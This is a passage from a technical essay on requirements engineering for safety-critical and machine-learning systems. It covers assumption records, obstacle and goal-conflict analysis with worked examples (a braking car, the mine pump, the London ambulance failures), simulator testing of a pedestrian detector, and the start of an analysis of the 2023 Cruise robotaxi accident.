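The operator was there to catch the system's mistakes, but rarely seeing mistakes on a familiar route encourages an operator to look away. Multiplying the chance of a system mistake by the chance of operator inattention, as if the two were independent, would have underestimated the risk.

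### Recording assumptions and reviewing them

A proof exposes some assumptions, because a refinement that lacks a needed premise fails the completeness test. Engineers have to collect others from experience. *An Environment-Driven Ontological Approach to Requirements Elicitation for Safety-Critical Systems* (Zhou, Hänninen and colleagues) suggests building checklists from earlier projects, standards, failure reports and the knowledge of safety experts, then linking each assumption to the requirements that depend on it. For example, a train that catches fire in a tunnel needs brakes that let it stop at the evacuation exit if there is one, and enough power to drive out if there isn't. Safety engineers should ask the rail operators about the exits, because the operators may know that one is out of use when the engineers do not.

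Zhou and colleagues present only a preliminary example, and the general problem remains open. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 75 papers, found recurring difficulties in acquiring domain knowledge, formalising it and maintaining it over the years.

A useful record states more than the assumption itself. For the braking car, one might look like this:

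| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Full braking slows the car by at least 7 m/s every second |
| Scope | Dry roads |
| Goal that relies on it | Avoid[PedestrianHit] |
| Evidence | Brake tests on dry asphalt |
| Owner | The brake engineer |
| Review when | The tyres change, the car enters a new city, or winter starts |
| If false | At 4 m/s², the car needs 31.1 m to stop from 50 km/h |

The brake engineer cannot keep the road dry, but can be responsible for noticing when the recorded assumption of a dry road is wrong. Reviews matter because the analysis is valid only for the environment the engineers examined. For example, Zhou and colleagues' train may need different requirements when two other cities order it. Between reviews, a monitor can check some assumptions while the car drives.

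For automated driving, the operational design domain (ODD) is the central record of this kind. In 2021, Heyn and colleagues still considered the lack of a common definition of a vehicle's ODD a significant problem. ISO 34503 (2023) explains how to specify an ODD and sorts its conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault because the intended function isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the safety work to AI components in road vehicles and the data used to train them. Excluding heavy rain from an ODD only protects people if the car or its driver can tell when the rain is heavy.

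### Why the list stays incomplete

No list of assumptions can be complete. A car's grip, for example, depends on fallen leaves, spilled oil, gravel and worn tyres, and someone can always think of another condition. A modeller could add "and nothing else interferes", but nobody could check that assumption.

The usual reply is that people can check and challenge an explicit list, but not assumptions that stay in the designers' heads. This works well for false assumptions that someone has written down. If someone had written "an aircraft on the ground has both shock absorbers compressed", any pilot who had landed in a crosswind could have objected that one wheel often touches first. Anyone who has watched a city street could likewise reject "pedestrians cross only at crossings".

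The reply is weaker for missing entries, because FAUST can reveal a missing premise only if the model has the terms to express it. The reply is weakest for the assumption that the road resembles the training images, which replaces an unknown number of conditions with a single line. Nobody could have learned from that assumption that the detector in Bennaceur and colleagues' simulations would miss children.

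A developer can also know about a limitation and fail to act on it. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations.

### How much deviation a controller tolerates

Since some assumptions will turn out false, it helps to know how far off they can be before the goal fails. With a pedestrian 20.7 m ahead, the braking car needs a deceleration of at least 7 m/s² to stop in time from 50 km/h, but only about 2.1 m/s² from 30 km/h. The slower design is therefore much safer in the rain, when braking is weaker.

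When engineers know the equations of a system, they can sometimes prove such margins in general. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a suitably designed controller keeps a system within its safe states despite small errors in the measured state. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) proves that controllers computed from a simplified, discrete model remain valid when the real system differs from the assumed system by a bounded amount.

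Nobody has usable equations for most learned controllers, so Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) treat both the system and the controller as black boxes in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*. They study controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from reward by trial and error, usually in a simulator. They describe the environment by parameters, such as how strongly a car responds to steering commands, each with a nominal value. The controller tolerates a deviation from these values if no run of the altered system violates the safety requirement, and its tolerance is the largest set of such deviations.

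Computing that set is intractable, so Zhang and colleagues search for the smallest deviation that breaks the requirement. For each run, they measure the margin by which it meets the requirement. If a quantity must stay above 3 and its value is 5, the margin is 2, and a negative margin means a violation. An outer search proposes deviations, and an inner search looks for the run with the lowest margin under each one. The outer search then moves towards small deviations that make the margin negative.

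The method found violations in all six simulated systems, which included a balancing pole and a lunar lander. The smallest violating deviation had a normalised distance from the nominal values of 0.020 for the lander and 0.256 for the pole. These distances depend on which parameters the engineers vary, so they are a rough guide at best. A search that combined distance and margin in a single objective missed the lander's violations. The approach can therefore prove that a controller does not tolerate a particular deviation, but a search that finds no violation proves nothing about the deviations it did not try.

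Some controllers fail even without a deviation. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests trained controllers in simulation and counts a run as a failure if the controller doesn't complete its task or violates safety. With no noise added, controllers trained with TRPO-Lagrangian passed in two settings, with an upper confidence limit of 1.04% on the failure rate. In a third setting, a simulated car, a controller trained with the same method failed the test.

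In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose which deviations to consider. In their models, a deviation is a set of extra steps that the environment might take. Even a small manufacturing cell has 2¹⁰¹ possible sets, most of them physically impossible. They use a language model to propose realistic steps, then a conventional program to check every combination of them. For the Therac-25, they find that the machine stays safe if the operator presses "enter" repeatedly, but not if the operator selects electron therapy by mistake. They link the mistaken selection to the real overdoses. Jackson attributed the overdoses to programming errors, but they could also be described as the result of a false assumption about the operator.

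The check is exhaustive only for the steps on the language model's list. In a case study of a communication protocol, Shih and colleagues judged 10 of the 16 steps proposed by GPT-5.2 feasible, and 60 of the 168 proposed by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only five feasible steps appeared on both lists, so GPT-5.2 missed at least 55 feasible steps and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed at least five. The check on Claude's longer list had not finished after 24 hours.

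## Finding the ways a goal can fail

Engineers can vary the environment until something breaks, or they can start from a goal, suppose that it has failed, and work out what would have made it fail. Van Lamsweerde and Letier developed this second kind of analysis because first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. For example, an editor's goal of getting every review back within four weeks can fail because a reviewer mistakes the deadline or a request gets lost.

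### What counts as an obstacle

An obstacle is a possible condition under which a goal fails. Formally, O is an obstacle to the goal G, given the known domain properties Dom, if it passes two tests:

- Obstruction: {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G
- Consistency: {O, Dom} ⊭ false

O passes the first test if the goal fails whenever O occurs, and the second if nothing known about the domain rules O out. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a running device has too little pressure. One candidate obstacle is that the alarm stays silent while the device is running, still starting up and low on pressure. This would violate the goal, but if the device can't be running and starting up at the same time, the engineer can discard the obstacle.

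A set of obstacles O1 to On is complete if the goal holds whenever none of them occurs:

{¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom} ⊨ G

Van Lamsweerde and Letier test this on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it is moving on the runway. Wheels turn only if they are out, nothing blocks them and the aircraft is not aquaplaning, which gives three obstacles. This set is complete only if Dom also states that the wheels of a moving aircraft do turn when all three conditions hold, so completeness depends on what Dom includes, even for the same aircraft.

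A written domain property can also be false. At Warsaw the left wheels were out and unblocked, but they stayed in the air for nine seconds after the right wheels touched down. A set of obstacles is therefore complete only relative to the written domain properties, some of which may be wrong.

Engineers can always complete a set of obstacles by adding a leftover one, in which the goal fails although none of the listed obstacles occurs. They then check whether Dom rules it out, and if not, look for causes. For example, someone who tries to picture an aircraft whose wheels are out, free and not aquaplaning but still don't turn might well think of a crosswind landing.

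### Working backwards from a missed pedestrian

Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend looking for obstacles to the leaf goals, because it is easier to refine what people want than what they don't want. For an Achieve goal, □(C → ◊T), their procedure has three steps:

1. Negate the goal, which gives ◊(C ∧ □¬T). At some point C holds and T never follows.
2. Find a condition N without which T cannot hold.
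3. Replace "T never follows" with "N never holds", and repeat the last two steps on N if necessary.

Each round gives a more specific obstacle. Engineers can stop once they can picture that obstacle happening and see what to do about it. They don't need a full list of domain properties before they begin, since they can ask experts at each step what T requires.

The braking detector's leaf goal was to report a pedestrian within 0.2 s of receiving an image that shows one in the path, and to keep reporting for as long as the images show one. The first half is □(Shown → ◊≤0.2s Reported). Its negation is ◊(Shown ∧ □≤0.2s ¬Reported), where □≤0.2s means "throughout the next 0.2 s". This means that at some point an image shows a pedestrian in the path and the detector doesn't report it within 0.2 s.

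The detector can report a pedestrian in time only if it processes the image within 0.2 s and its confidence that the image shows a pedestrian exceeds a threshold. Negating these conditions gives two narrower obstacles, a late result and low confidence. An engineer can measure processing time on the car's computer. Low confidence is harder to act on because nobody can see it by looking at the street, so the engineer has to ask what high confidence requires.

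Suppose, for illustration, that tests point to two conditions. The pedestrian must be at least 60 pixels tall in the image, and must stand out from the background. Suppose also that a person *h* metres tall, *d* metres from the camera, is 1,000 × *h* ÷ *d* pixels tall in the image. The obstacles then form a tree:

- An image shows a pedestrian in the path, and no report follows within 0.2 s.
  - The detector takes longer than 0.2 s over the image.
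  - The detector finishes in time, but its confidence is too low.
    - The pedestrian is less than 60 pixels tall.
      - The pedestrian is far away (for an adult of 1.7 m, beyond 28.3 m).
      - The pedestrian is short (at 20.7 m, under 1.24 m).
    - The pedestrian does not stand out from the background.
      - There is fog.
      - The clothing resembles the background.

An adult 40 m ahead goes unreported, which violates the leaf goal but does no harm, because the car needs only 20.7 m to react and stop. The leaf goal was stricter than necessary. But a child one metre tall is only 48 pixels high at 20.7 m, and reaches 60 pixels only when the car is 16.7 m away. That is 4 m less than the car needs to stop, so it hits the child at about 27 km/h.

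The step from low confidence to small size is the weak one. The 60-pixel rule only summarises test results, and detecting a single 50-pixel child would refute it. Small size probably just makes a miss more likely, but a condition counts as an obstacle only if the goal fails every time the condition holds. Conditions that only raise the chance of failure need probabilities attached.

A complete set of obstacles is even harder to obtain. It would require a domain property that the detector, if it finishes in time, reports every pedestrian who is tall enough and stands out, but it is uncertain whether a trained detector does this. The list therefore has to include the obstacle that the detector misses a pedestrian in a clear image.

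### What to do about an obstacle

Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe several ways to resolve an obstacle. Applied to the braking car, they might look like this:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevent the obstacle | Fit a camera with a quarter more resolution, so that a one-metre child is 60 pixels tall at 20.7 m |
| Reassign the goal | Let a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, report pedestrians instead of the camera's detector |
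| Weaken the goal | Require reports only of pedestrians within 20.7 m |
| Restore the goal afterwards | If the detector's program hangs, restart it within a second |
| Mitigate the consequences | If the detector is unsure, brake gently at once |
| Tolerate the obstacle | Accept that emergency braking spoils a smooth ride |

They also suggest going back up the goal tree and choosing a different refinement, which they consider one of the most effective responses. For example, a car that slows to 30 km/h needs only 9.1 m to stop, and a one-metre child at that distance is 110 pixels tall.

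Mitigation can satisfy a higher-level goal even when the obstructed goal fails. For example, if water flows into a mine faster than the pumps can remove it, the mine will flood, but an alarm that gets the miners out in time will still keep them from drowning.

Weakening a goal needs the most care. Limiting the detector's goal to 20.7 m does not reduce safety, because the car can still stop. The engineers could also limit it to pedestrians at least 1.24 m tall. That would remove the obstacle from the model, but the car would still hit small children. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's procedure offers some protection because it requires engineers to carry every weakening through the rest of the tree. Few people would accept the resulting top goal, "the car hits no pedestrian who is at least 1.24 m tall".

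Adding a goal to deal with an obstacle also adds new ways to fail, and the new goal may conflict with existing ones. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis until they can accept the remaining obstacles. Obstacles that are more likely or would have worse consequences deserve more effort.

### The London ambulance failures

Van Lamsweerde and Letier used the London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch system, which failed twice in the autumn of 1992, as their main test. They reconstructed a goal model from the official inquiry's report, beginning with the goal that every incident be resolved. They refined this goal into leaf goals for the dispatch software, the radio network, the station printers, the vehicle terminals and the crews, then derived obstacles to the leaf goals.

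One leaf goal is that an ambulance sent to an incident no more than 11 minutes away arrives within 11 minutes. To do so, the ambulance must stay assigned to the incident and keep getting closer to it. Negating the first condition gives the obstacle that somebody cancels the assignment or changes the destination. Negating the second gives the obstacle that the ambulance stops or goes the wrong way, perhaps because it has broken down, is stuck in traffic, or has a crew who don't know the area.

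They then compared their list with what had gone wrong in 1992 and found that it covered the reported problems. These included crews taking a different vehicle from the one allocated, crews forgetting to press the status buttons or pressing them in the wrong order, and messages being lost in radio blackspots. The list also contained many obstacles that had not occurred.

The service could respond in several ways when a crew takes the wrong vehicle. It could have the crew report the switch, so that the software records the right ambulance. It could stop vehicles from leaving without an order. Or it could leave the location off the printed order and show it only on the terminal inside the allocated ambulance, though this would be risky if the terminals often broke down. To keep crews from getting lost, the redesigned system divided the city into areas and sent local ambulances, as the old system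 had done before the failed one dropped the practice.

The case is weak evidence that the method predicts failures. Van Lamsweerde and Letier built their model, including some of its goals, from a report that explained what had gone wrong, so it would be surprising if their obstacles had missed the reported problems. A blind test would give engineers only the documents from before the failures. The case does show that the derivations work on a real system and yield obstacles specific enough to respond to. It also shows a limitation of listing obstacles one by one, since Van Lamsweerde and Letier note that in 1992 several obstacles occurred together and worsened one another's effects.

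### Learning obstacles from successes and failures

Working backwards by hand is slow and depends on choosing the right domain property at each step. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues (2012) automated much of this work in *Generating obstacle conditions for requirements completeness*. Their software builds a model of all the behaviour the domain properties allow, then looks in it for traces (histories of behaviour) in which the goal fails and others in which it succeeds. A learning program then searches for a condition present in the failing traces and absent from the successful ones.

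Their small example is a train that must stop when a signal shows "stop". The domain properties are that the train stops only if the driver responds, and only if the signal is visible. The steps are:

1. A model checker, which searches the model for violations of a formula, looks for a failed trace. It finds one in which the signal changes to "stop" and the driver ignores it.
2. The model checker looks for a successful trace, and finds one in which the signal changes to "stop" and the train stops.
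3. The learning program proposes an obstacle that fits the failed trace but not the successful one: the signal shows "stop" and the driver does not respond.
4. An engineer decides whether the obstacle matters. If so, the software adds its negation to the model, which removes all failures of this kind, and the search begins again.

The second round finds a failure in which something such as fog hides the signal, and after that the model checker finds no more failures. In the second step, the software has to avoid traces in which the signal never shows "stop". Those traces also satisfy the goal, but only vacuously, so the learning program would learn nothing from them about stopping trains.

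Alrajeh and colleagues prove that this loop can always reach a set of obstacles that is complete relative to the domain properties. The complete set for the train contains two obstacles and leaves out brake failure, because nobody had written a domain property about brakes. An engineer can add properties between rounds, and the obstacles found so far may suggest which properties are missing.

On the London ambulance model, the software found all the obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand, plus some new ones, such as an ambulance losing its allocation to an incident after setting out. Some of the obstacles it proposed were too general. With few examples to learn from, it might list an unresponsive driver as an obstacle even when the signal does not show "stop". Alrajeh and colleagues report that supplying more successful traces helps.

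All of these traces come from a model that engineers wrote. Nobody can write such a model for a trained pedestrian detector, so engineers have to run the detector to get its failed and successful traces.

### Breeding failures in a simulator

Bennaceur and colleagues do this with the simplified braking car, using a framework they call REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail). Its three phases are finding failures, interpreting them as obstacles, and making a repair. The car drives in CARLA, a city traffic simulator, and uses YOLOv5s as its detector.

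To find failures, engineers write a grammar that defines the permitted scenarios. Each scenario combines an actor, an environment and a behaviour, such as a child, fog and a crossing from left to right. An evolutionary algorithm generates a population of scenarios from the grammar and favours those in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes unnecessarily, so that later generations contain more failures. Every scenario follows the grammar, so the engineers can trace a failure to named features of the scene.

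One approach passes a failure on for analysis only if the scenario was admissible, meaning physically plausible and inside the car's operational design domain. Other failures are classed as spurious. For example, missing a pedestrian in extreme fog is spurious, but missing a child in clear weather is not.

Bennaceur and colleagues then varied a few features at a time and held the others fixed:

| What varied | Runs | Result |
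|---|---|---|
| Distance and crossing direction | 15 per combination and type of pedestrian | Failures at short distance, including with an adult |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 per type of pedestrian | Adults mostly detected, with late braking in at least one case of bright clothing; children unreliable |
| Adult or child, in 50% fog | 5 per type of pedestrian | Children missed every time; adults sometimes detected late |

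These runs, together with the comparison of adults and children in clear weather, gave three groups of obstacles: pedestrians who are too small in the image, pedestrians who don't stand out, and poor visibility. The grouping was largely manual. Bennaceur and colleagues mention Alrajeh and colleagues' approach of learning from traces as a way to automate it.

Other detectors also miss children more often than adults, including on real streets. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compares eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets. Children had significantly higher miss rates in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and the average difference was 20.14%. Tests can also vary features other than size, clothing and weather. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) breaks down miss rates by the position of a pedestrian's legs and elbows, the direction the body faces and which joints are hidden.

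### Repairing the braking car

Bennaceur and colleagues tried five kinds of repair:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector, YOLOv5m | Accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and processing time from 5.62 to 7.22 ms; the car still braked too late at short distance |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the previously failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
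| Brief retraining on 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%; the failures with children and in fog remained |
| Cautious braking | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs); the failures with adults in clothing of varying brightness disappeared |
| More precise requirements | Explicit limits on visibility, thresholds for processing time and confidence, and weaker braking guarantees when the detector is unsure |

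Accuracy here is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the detector finds and locates objects in an image. They attribute the larger detector's late braking to its longer processing time. That is hard to believe, because the difference is 1.6 ms and a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in that time. Unless something else in the system multiplied the delay, the late braking probably had another cause.

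With cautious braking, the car begins to brake when the detector is 30% confident, brakes harder as confidence rises, and brakes fully above 85%. This is mitigation in van Lamsweerde and Letier's sense because the detector is unchanged and still fails to recognise the child with confidence, but the car usually stops. The car presumably also brakes more often for things that are not pedestrians. Bennaceur and colleagues don't report how often that happened, so the 8% doesn't account for this side of the trade-off.

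Fine-tuning gave the best figures, but the 1,000 examples came from CARLA-BSP, a dataset made with the same simulator. The detector was first trained on photographs of real people, so part of its improvement may come from learning how CARLA draws children. The tests can't separate this from a better ability to recognise children in general, which is the only improvement that would help on a real street.

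The number of runs is also small. If the runs are independent, 2 collisions in 25 are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 26%. The original fog tests used five runs for each type of pedestrian, and even five successes would not rule out a failure rate of 45%. The drop from 100% to 8% is too large to be luck, but the remaining risk could be several times higher than 8%.

More test runs would not settle where to draw the line between admissible and spurious failures. Bennaceur and colleagues count 50% fog as admissible because a real car could plausibly meet it. If they had set the limit at 40%, the same missed children would have counted as spurious failures and dropped out of the requirements analysis. Whoever sets the limit can therefore rule out a failure by definition, much as an engineer can by weakening a goal. Setting the limit before the tests would help. Bennaceur and colleagues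 want stakeholders to judge which failures are acceptable, but no stakeholders or practitioners took part in their evaluation.

The search covers only failures the grammar can express, so it isn't guaranteed to find every failure. Covering a dog running into the road, for example, would need new rules. The evaluation did not compare REAL with another way of working, and fine-tuning would presumably have helped even engineers who had never drawn a goal model. REAL adds a record of which obstacle each repair addresses and which requirement or assumption it affects.

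They also don't claim that the cycle of finding and repairing failures ever ends. In one round, changing the detector and the confidence thresholds reduced the number of missed children but caused more frequent unnecessary braking, which counted against the soft goal of smooth driving.

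## Finding conflicts between goals

In REAL, a repair that helped the detector miss fewer children also increased needless braking, because two goals depended on that detector. Obstacle analysis examines goals one at a time, so it can overlook such conflicts. A system may be able to meet either of two goals alone, and usually both together, but still face situations in which it must break one.

The simplest conflict is a contradiction. A railway that wants its train doors closed at all times and also wants passengers to board has contradictory goals, because no history of the system satisfies both. The consistency test for refinements catches this. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, introduced a weaker kind of conflict called divergence. Divergent goals are compatible in general, but the system cannot meet them all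 once some boundary condition B occurs. B has to pass three tests:

- Inconsistency: {B, G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊨ false
- Minimality: without any one of the goals, B, the other goals and Dom ⊭ false
- Non-triviality: B is not simply ¬(G1 ∧ … ∧ Gn)

The first test requires that the goals cannot all hold if B occurs. The second ensures that every goal takes part in the conflict and that B can occur. The third excludes the trivial case where B only states that the goals do not all hold. With only one goal, the first two tests are the two tests for an obstacle.

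### The mine pump

The standard example is software that controls a pump in a mine. High water can flood the mine, and running the pump when methane is present can cause an explosion. Let *h* mean that the water is high, *m* that methane is present and *p* that the pump is on. The two goals are:

- NoFlooding: □(h → ○p)
- NoExplosion: □(m → ○¬p)

There is also a domain property, □((p ∧ ○p) → ○○¬h), which means that if the pump is on for two ticks in a row, the water is not high at the next tick. The boundary condition is ◊(h ∧ m), meaning that at some tick the water is high and there is methane.

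At the next tick, NoFlooding requires the pump to be on and NoExplosion requires it to be off, so B passes the first test. If the engineers drop either goal, the software can satisfy the other, so B passes the second. B also differs from the negation of the goals, because the pump could violate NoFlooding by staying off when the water is high and there is no methane.

The consistency test misses this conflict because it only requires one history in which both goals hold, such as one where the mine never has methane. Each goal also passes the realizability test by itself, since the software can read both sensors and control the pump. But the software can't guarantee both goals together, because it doesn't control the methane. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018), in *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification*, used a synthesis program and found that no controller could meet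 both goals. They also found that no controller could avoid ◊(h ∧ m), which explains why the goals can't both be met.

### Conflicts that appear during refinement

The mine's owners probably started with two broader goals, that the mine should not flood and that it should not explode. Both are reasonable, and they have no terms in common. The conflict appears only when engineers work out how the system will meet them and find that meeting each goal involves setting the same switch. Leaf goals that constrain the same variable are therefore a good place to start looking for conflicts.

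The braking car can have a similar conflict. Suppose its makers add the goal that no vehicle hits it from behind, and refine this into a limit on the controller, which must brake at no more than 3 m/s² when a vehicle follows within 10 m. The controller already has the goal of braking fully whenever the detector reports a pedestrian. The boundary condition is a pedestrian report while a vehicle is within 10 m behind. If the controller brakes gently from 50 km/h, the car hits a pedestrian 20.7 m ahead at about 38 km/h. If it brakes fully, it exceeds the limit and the vehicle behind may hit it.

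A shared variable suggests that two goals may conflict but doesn't prove it. Goals can also conflict over something that none of them mentions, such as the half-second that sensing, control and braking must share.

### Searching for boundary conditions

The 1998 method included patterns for common pairs of goals, each with a ready-made boundary condition. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, replaced the patterns with a search in three steps:

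1. The program builds a tableau, a finite graph that represents every history in which the goals and domain properties hold.
2. It looks for conditions that would force a history off the graph. Each is a candidate.
3. It tests the candidates with a satisfiability checker, which determines whether any history satisfies a given formula. For *n* goals this takes *n* + 1 checks, one with all the goals and one with each goal left out.

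The last step ensures that the program reports only boundary conditions, but the program can miss some. In one of Degiovanni and colleagues' examples, one goal is that *p* holds at every tick after the first, and the other is that *p* is false at some tick. These goals conflict if *p* holds at the first tick. The program cannot find this condition, which is just *p*, because it only produces formulas with a temporal operator.

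The tableau also grows quickly with the number of goals. The 2018 genetic algorithm avoids building one. It starts with fragments of the goals and domain properties, changes and combines them at random, and favours the formulas that come closest to passing the three tests. It found boundary conditions for all 16 specifications in the evaluation, whereas the tableau program exceeded a three-hour limit on six of them. Finding the first condition for the mine pump took two seconds on average. For a model of the London ambulance system it took 26 minutes, and seven of the ten runs found nothing.

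Successful runs often find too much. One run produced 53 boundary conditions for the mine pump, which has only two goals, and one produced 129 for the ambulance system. Discarding every condition that implies a more general one cut these to nine and eight, but even the shorter lists contain conditions of little use. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) gives this example for the pump, where ∨ means "or":

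(h ∧ ○¬p) ∨ ◊(m ∧ ○p)

The negation of the two goals is ◊(h ∧ ○¬p) ∨ ◊(m ∧ ○p). The condition differs from this negation by a single ◊, which is enough to pass the non-triviality test. But it only describes a pump that breaks one goal or the other, without explaining why the pump would have to. Similar formulas exist for almost any pair of goals, including pairs that a controller can always meet.

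This matters when engineers use the search to check a repair. Suppose they weaken NoFlooding to require the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane. The genetic algorithm still finds 43 boundary conditions for the new goals, three of which remain after filtering, and Degiovanni and colleagues conclude that these need further attention. But a controller that runs the pump exactly when the water is high and there is no methane meets both new goals, whatever the water and the methane do within the domain property. By the first test, no boundary condition can occur while both goals hold, so this controller avoids all 43 of these ways for the pump to misbehave.

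Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter filter in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* They take two boundary conditions and remove from each the situations the other covers. If both remainders are still boundary conditions, the two describe different conflicts and engineers should see both. If a remainder is no longer a boundary condition, its original condition describes the same conflict as the other, and engineers can drop it. In one of their examples, a long formula for the pump covers five situations. In four, the pump is off at the tick after high water, which merely violates NoFlooding. In the fifth, high water and methane occur together, which ◊(h ∧ m) already covers, so the formula adds nothing to it.

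### Ranking by likelihood

Engineers with several boundary conditions want to deal with the most likely first, but early in a project they may have no statistics. In *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting*, Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues (2018) instead estimate likelihood by counting histories. For each length *k*, they take the histories that satisfy the domain properties and calculate the share in which the boundary condition first occurs at tick *k*.

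For the mine pump, they compare ◊(h ∧ m) with the long formula that Luo and colleagues later analysed. The share for ◊(h ∧ m) falls from 22% at one tick to 2% at ten and practically zero at 50, while that for the long formula settles at 6.2%. They therefore advise engineers to deal with the long formula first.

That advice looks wrong. Luo and colleagues removed the four situations that merely violate NoFlooding and found that ◊(h ∧ m) was then the more likely condition. The falling share is also weak evidence that high water and methane rarely coincide. If they often coincide, they will usually have done so long before tick 50, so tick 50 will seldom be the first time. The steady 6.2% is also hard to explain, because an event cannot have a 6% chance of happening for the first time at each of a thousand ticks.

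Even a correct count would give every history equal weight. The formulas don't specify how often methane occurs, which in a real mine may be every day or once in ten years.

### Automated repair

Once engineers know a boundary condition, they can change the goals so that the software has a permissible action when it occurs. *ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) automates this by editing the goals while leaving the domain properties unchanged. It scores each new set of goals on whether they are consistent, how many of the boundary conditions they resolve, and how closely they match the original goals in wording and the behaviour they allow.

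They tested the program on 25 specifications from the literature. Each of its two genetic algorithms found at least one repair for every specification, and usually no more than eight, which is few enough for an engineer to read. For eight specifications they also had repairs written by people, and the program reproduced three of these or found more general versions of them.

The mine pump was one of the three. People had proposed two repairs for it:

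| Repair | New goal | With high water and methane |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken NoFlooding | □(h ∧ ¬m → ○p) | The pump stays off and the mine may flood |
| Weaken NoExplosion | □(m ∧ ¬h → ○¬p) | The pump runs and the mine may explode |

The program can generate both repairs, each of which adds one condition to one goal. One version of the search combines the four scores into a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.7 on resolving boundary conditions and 0.1 on each of the others. Another version needs no weights because it keeps every repair that no other repair beats on all scores. None of the scores reflects whether an explosion is worse than a flood, so with either version a person still has to choose between the two risks.

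Sometimes a conflict can be resolved without weakening either goal. The braking car could slow to 30 km/h near crossings, as in the alternative refinement. Even if it then braked at only 3 m/s² to protect the vehicle behind, it would stop within 15.7 m, short of a pedestrian 20.7 m ahead. ACoRe only rewrites the goals it receives, using the terms they already contain, so it cannot propose a lower speed if those goals don't mention speed. It also cannot add an alarm that gets the miners out before the mine floods.

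### What training does with an unresolved conflict

A satisfiability checker can report that goals conflict, but training a detector gives no such warning. The developer assigns a weight to each kind of error, and the training program minimises the weighted sum and produces a detector even when the goals are incompatible.

Suppose the weights make a missed pedestrian 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Let *q* be the chance that an image shows a pedestrian in the path. Braking has an expected cost of 1 − *q*, because it is a mistake only if nobody is there. Not braking has an expected cost of 99*q*. Braking is cheaper if

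99q > 1 − q, which means q > 0.01

A system that minimises this penalty therefore brakes whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 1%. Just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 stops are unnecessary. In general, if a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*), so it is 10% when *r* is 9 and 0.1% when *r* is 999.

The choice of 99 determines how much needless braking passengers and following drivers must accept to protect people on the crossing. Any of these people may be unaware of the number. The developer may have picked it because it gave the best score on a test set, and may not have thought of it as a choice between goals. The same choice can be made without picking a number, since including every pedestrian image twice in the training set has the same effect on the sum as doubling the weight on misses.

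Rewards work the same way. If a driving agent earns 1 point for each second it saves and loses 100,000 for a collision, it does best by accepting an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision whenever that saves more than ten seconds. Few people would agree to that rule if asked directly.

### Priorities and constraints

Developers can state the choice more openly, but each way of doing so has a cost.

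| Method | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm | Few people can tell from the number what the car will do |
| Strict priority | Choose the safest action, and consider comfort only to break ties | Comfort almost never counts |
| Constraint | Keep the risk of a collision below a stated limit, then minimise journey time | Somebody must defend the limit, and sometimes no action meets it |
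| Rule for the boundary condition | If a pedestrian is ahead and a vehicle close behind, brake fully | It covers only the conflicts that somebody has found |

Strict priority suits the mine pump, where the software only turns the pump on or off and the engineers can rank explosion above flooding. It works badly when every action carries some risk. Two speeds rarely have exactly the same chance of a collision, so a car that put avoiding collisions strictly first would always choose the safer speed and barely move.

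A constraint avoids this by letting the car treat all sufficiently safe actions as equal. But the car may have no action that is safe enough, so the developers also need a fallback. Training usually enforces a constraint only on average, so individual runs can still exceed the limit. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian, the method behind some of the controllers in *CORE-RL*, adjusts a weight on violations during training until the average amount of violation falls to the limit.

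That method uses a weight internally, and a well-chosen weight can often produce the same behaviour as a constraint. But a constraint is easier for other people to check. For example, a city council can debate a limit of one collision per million crossings and later count the collisions, but it would have difficulty debating or checking a penalty of 100,000 points.

### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her, dragged her 20 feet (6 m) and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

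*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) analyses the accident using an external investigation that Cruise commissioned and released in partly redacted form. According to the investigation, the taxi dragged the woman because it was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", a state meant to be safe after something goes wrong, and did not detect her underneath it. It began to move almost at once, before the remote assistance staff could assess the situation.

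The accident can be described as a conflict between two reasonable goals, where *d* is some deadline:

- Stay put: □(Collision → Still W Confirmed). After a collision, the car does not move unless a person confirms that it can.
- Clear the lane: □(StoppedInLane → ◊≤d OutOfLane). A car that has stopped in a traffic lane leaves it within *d*.

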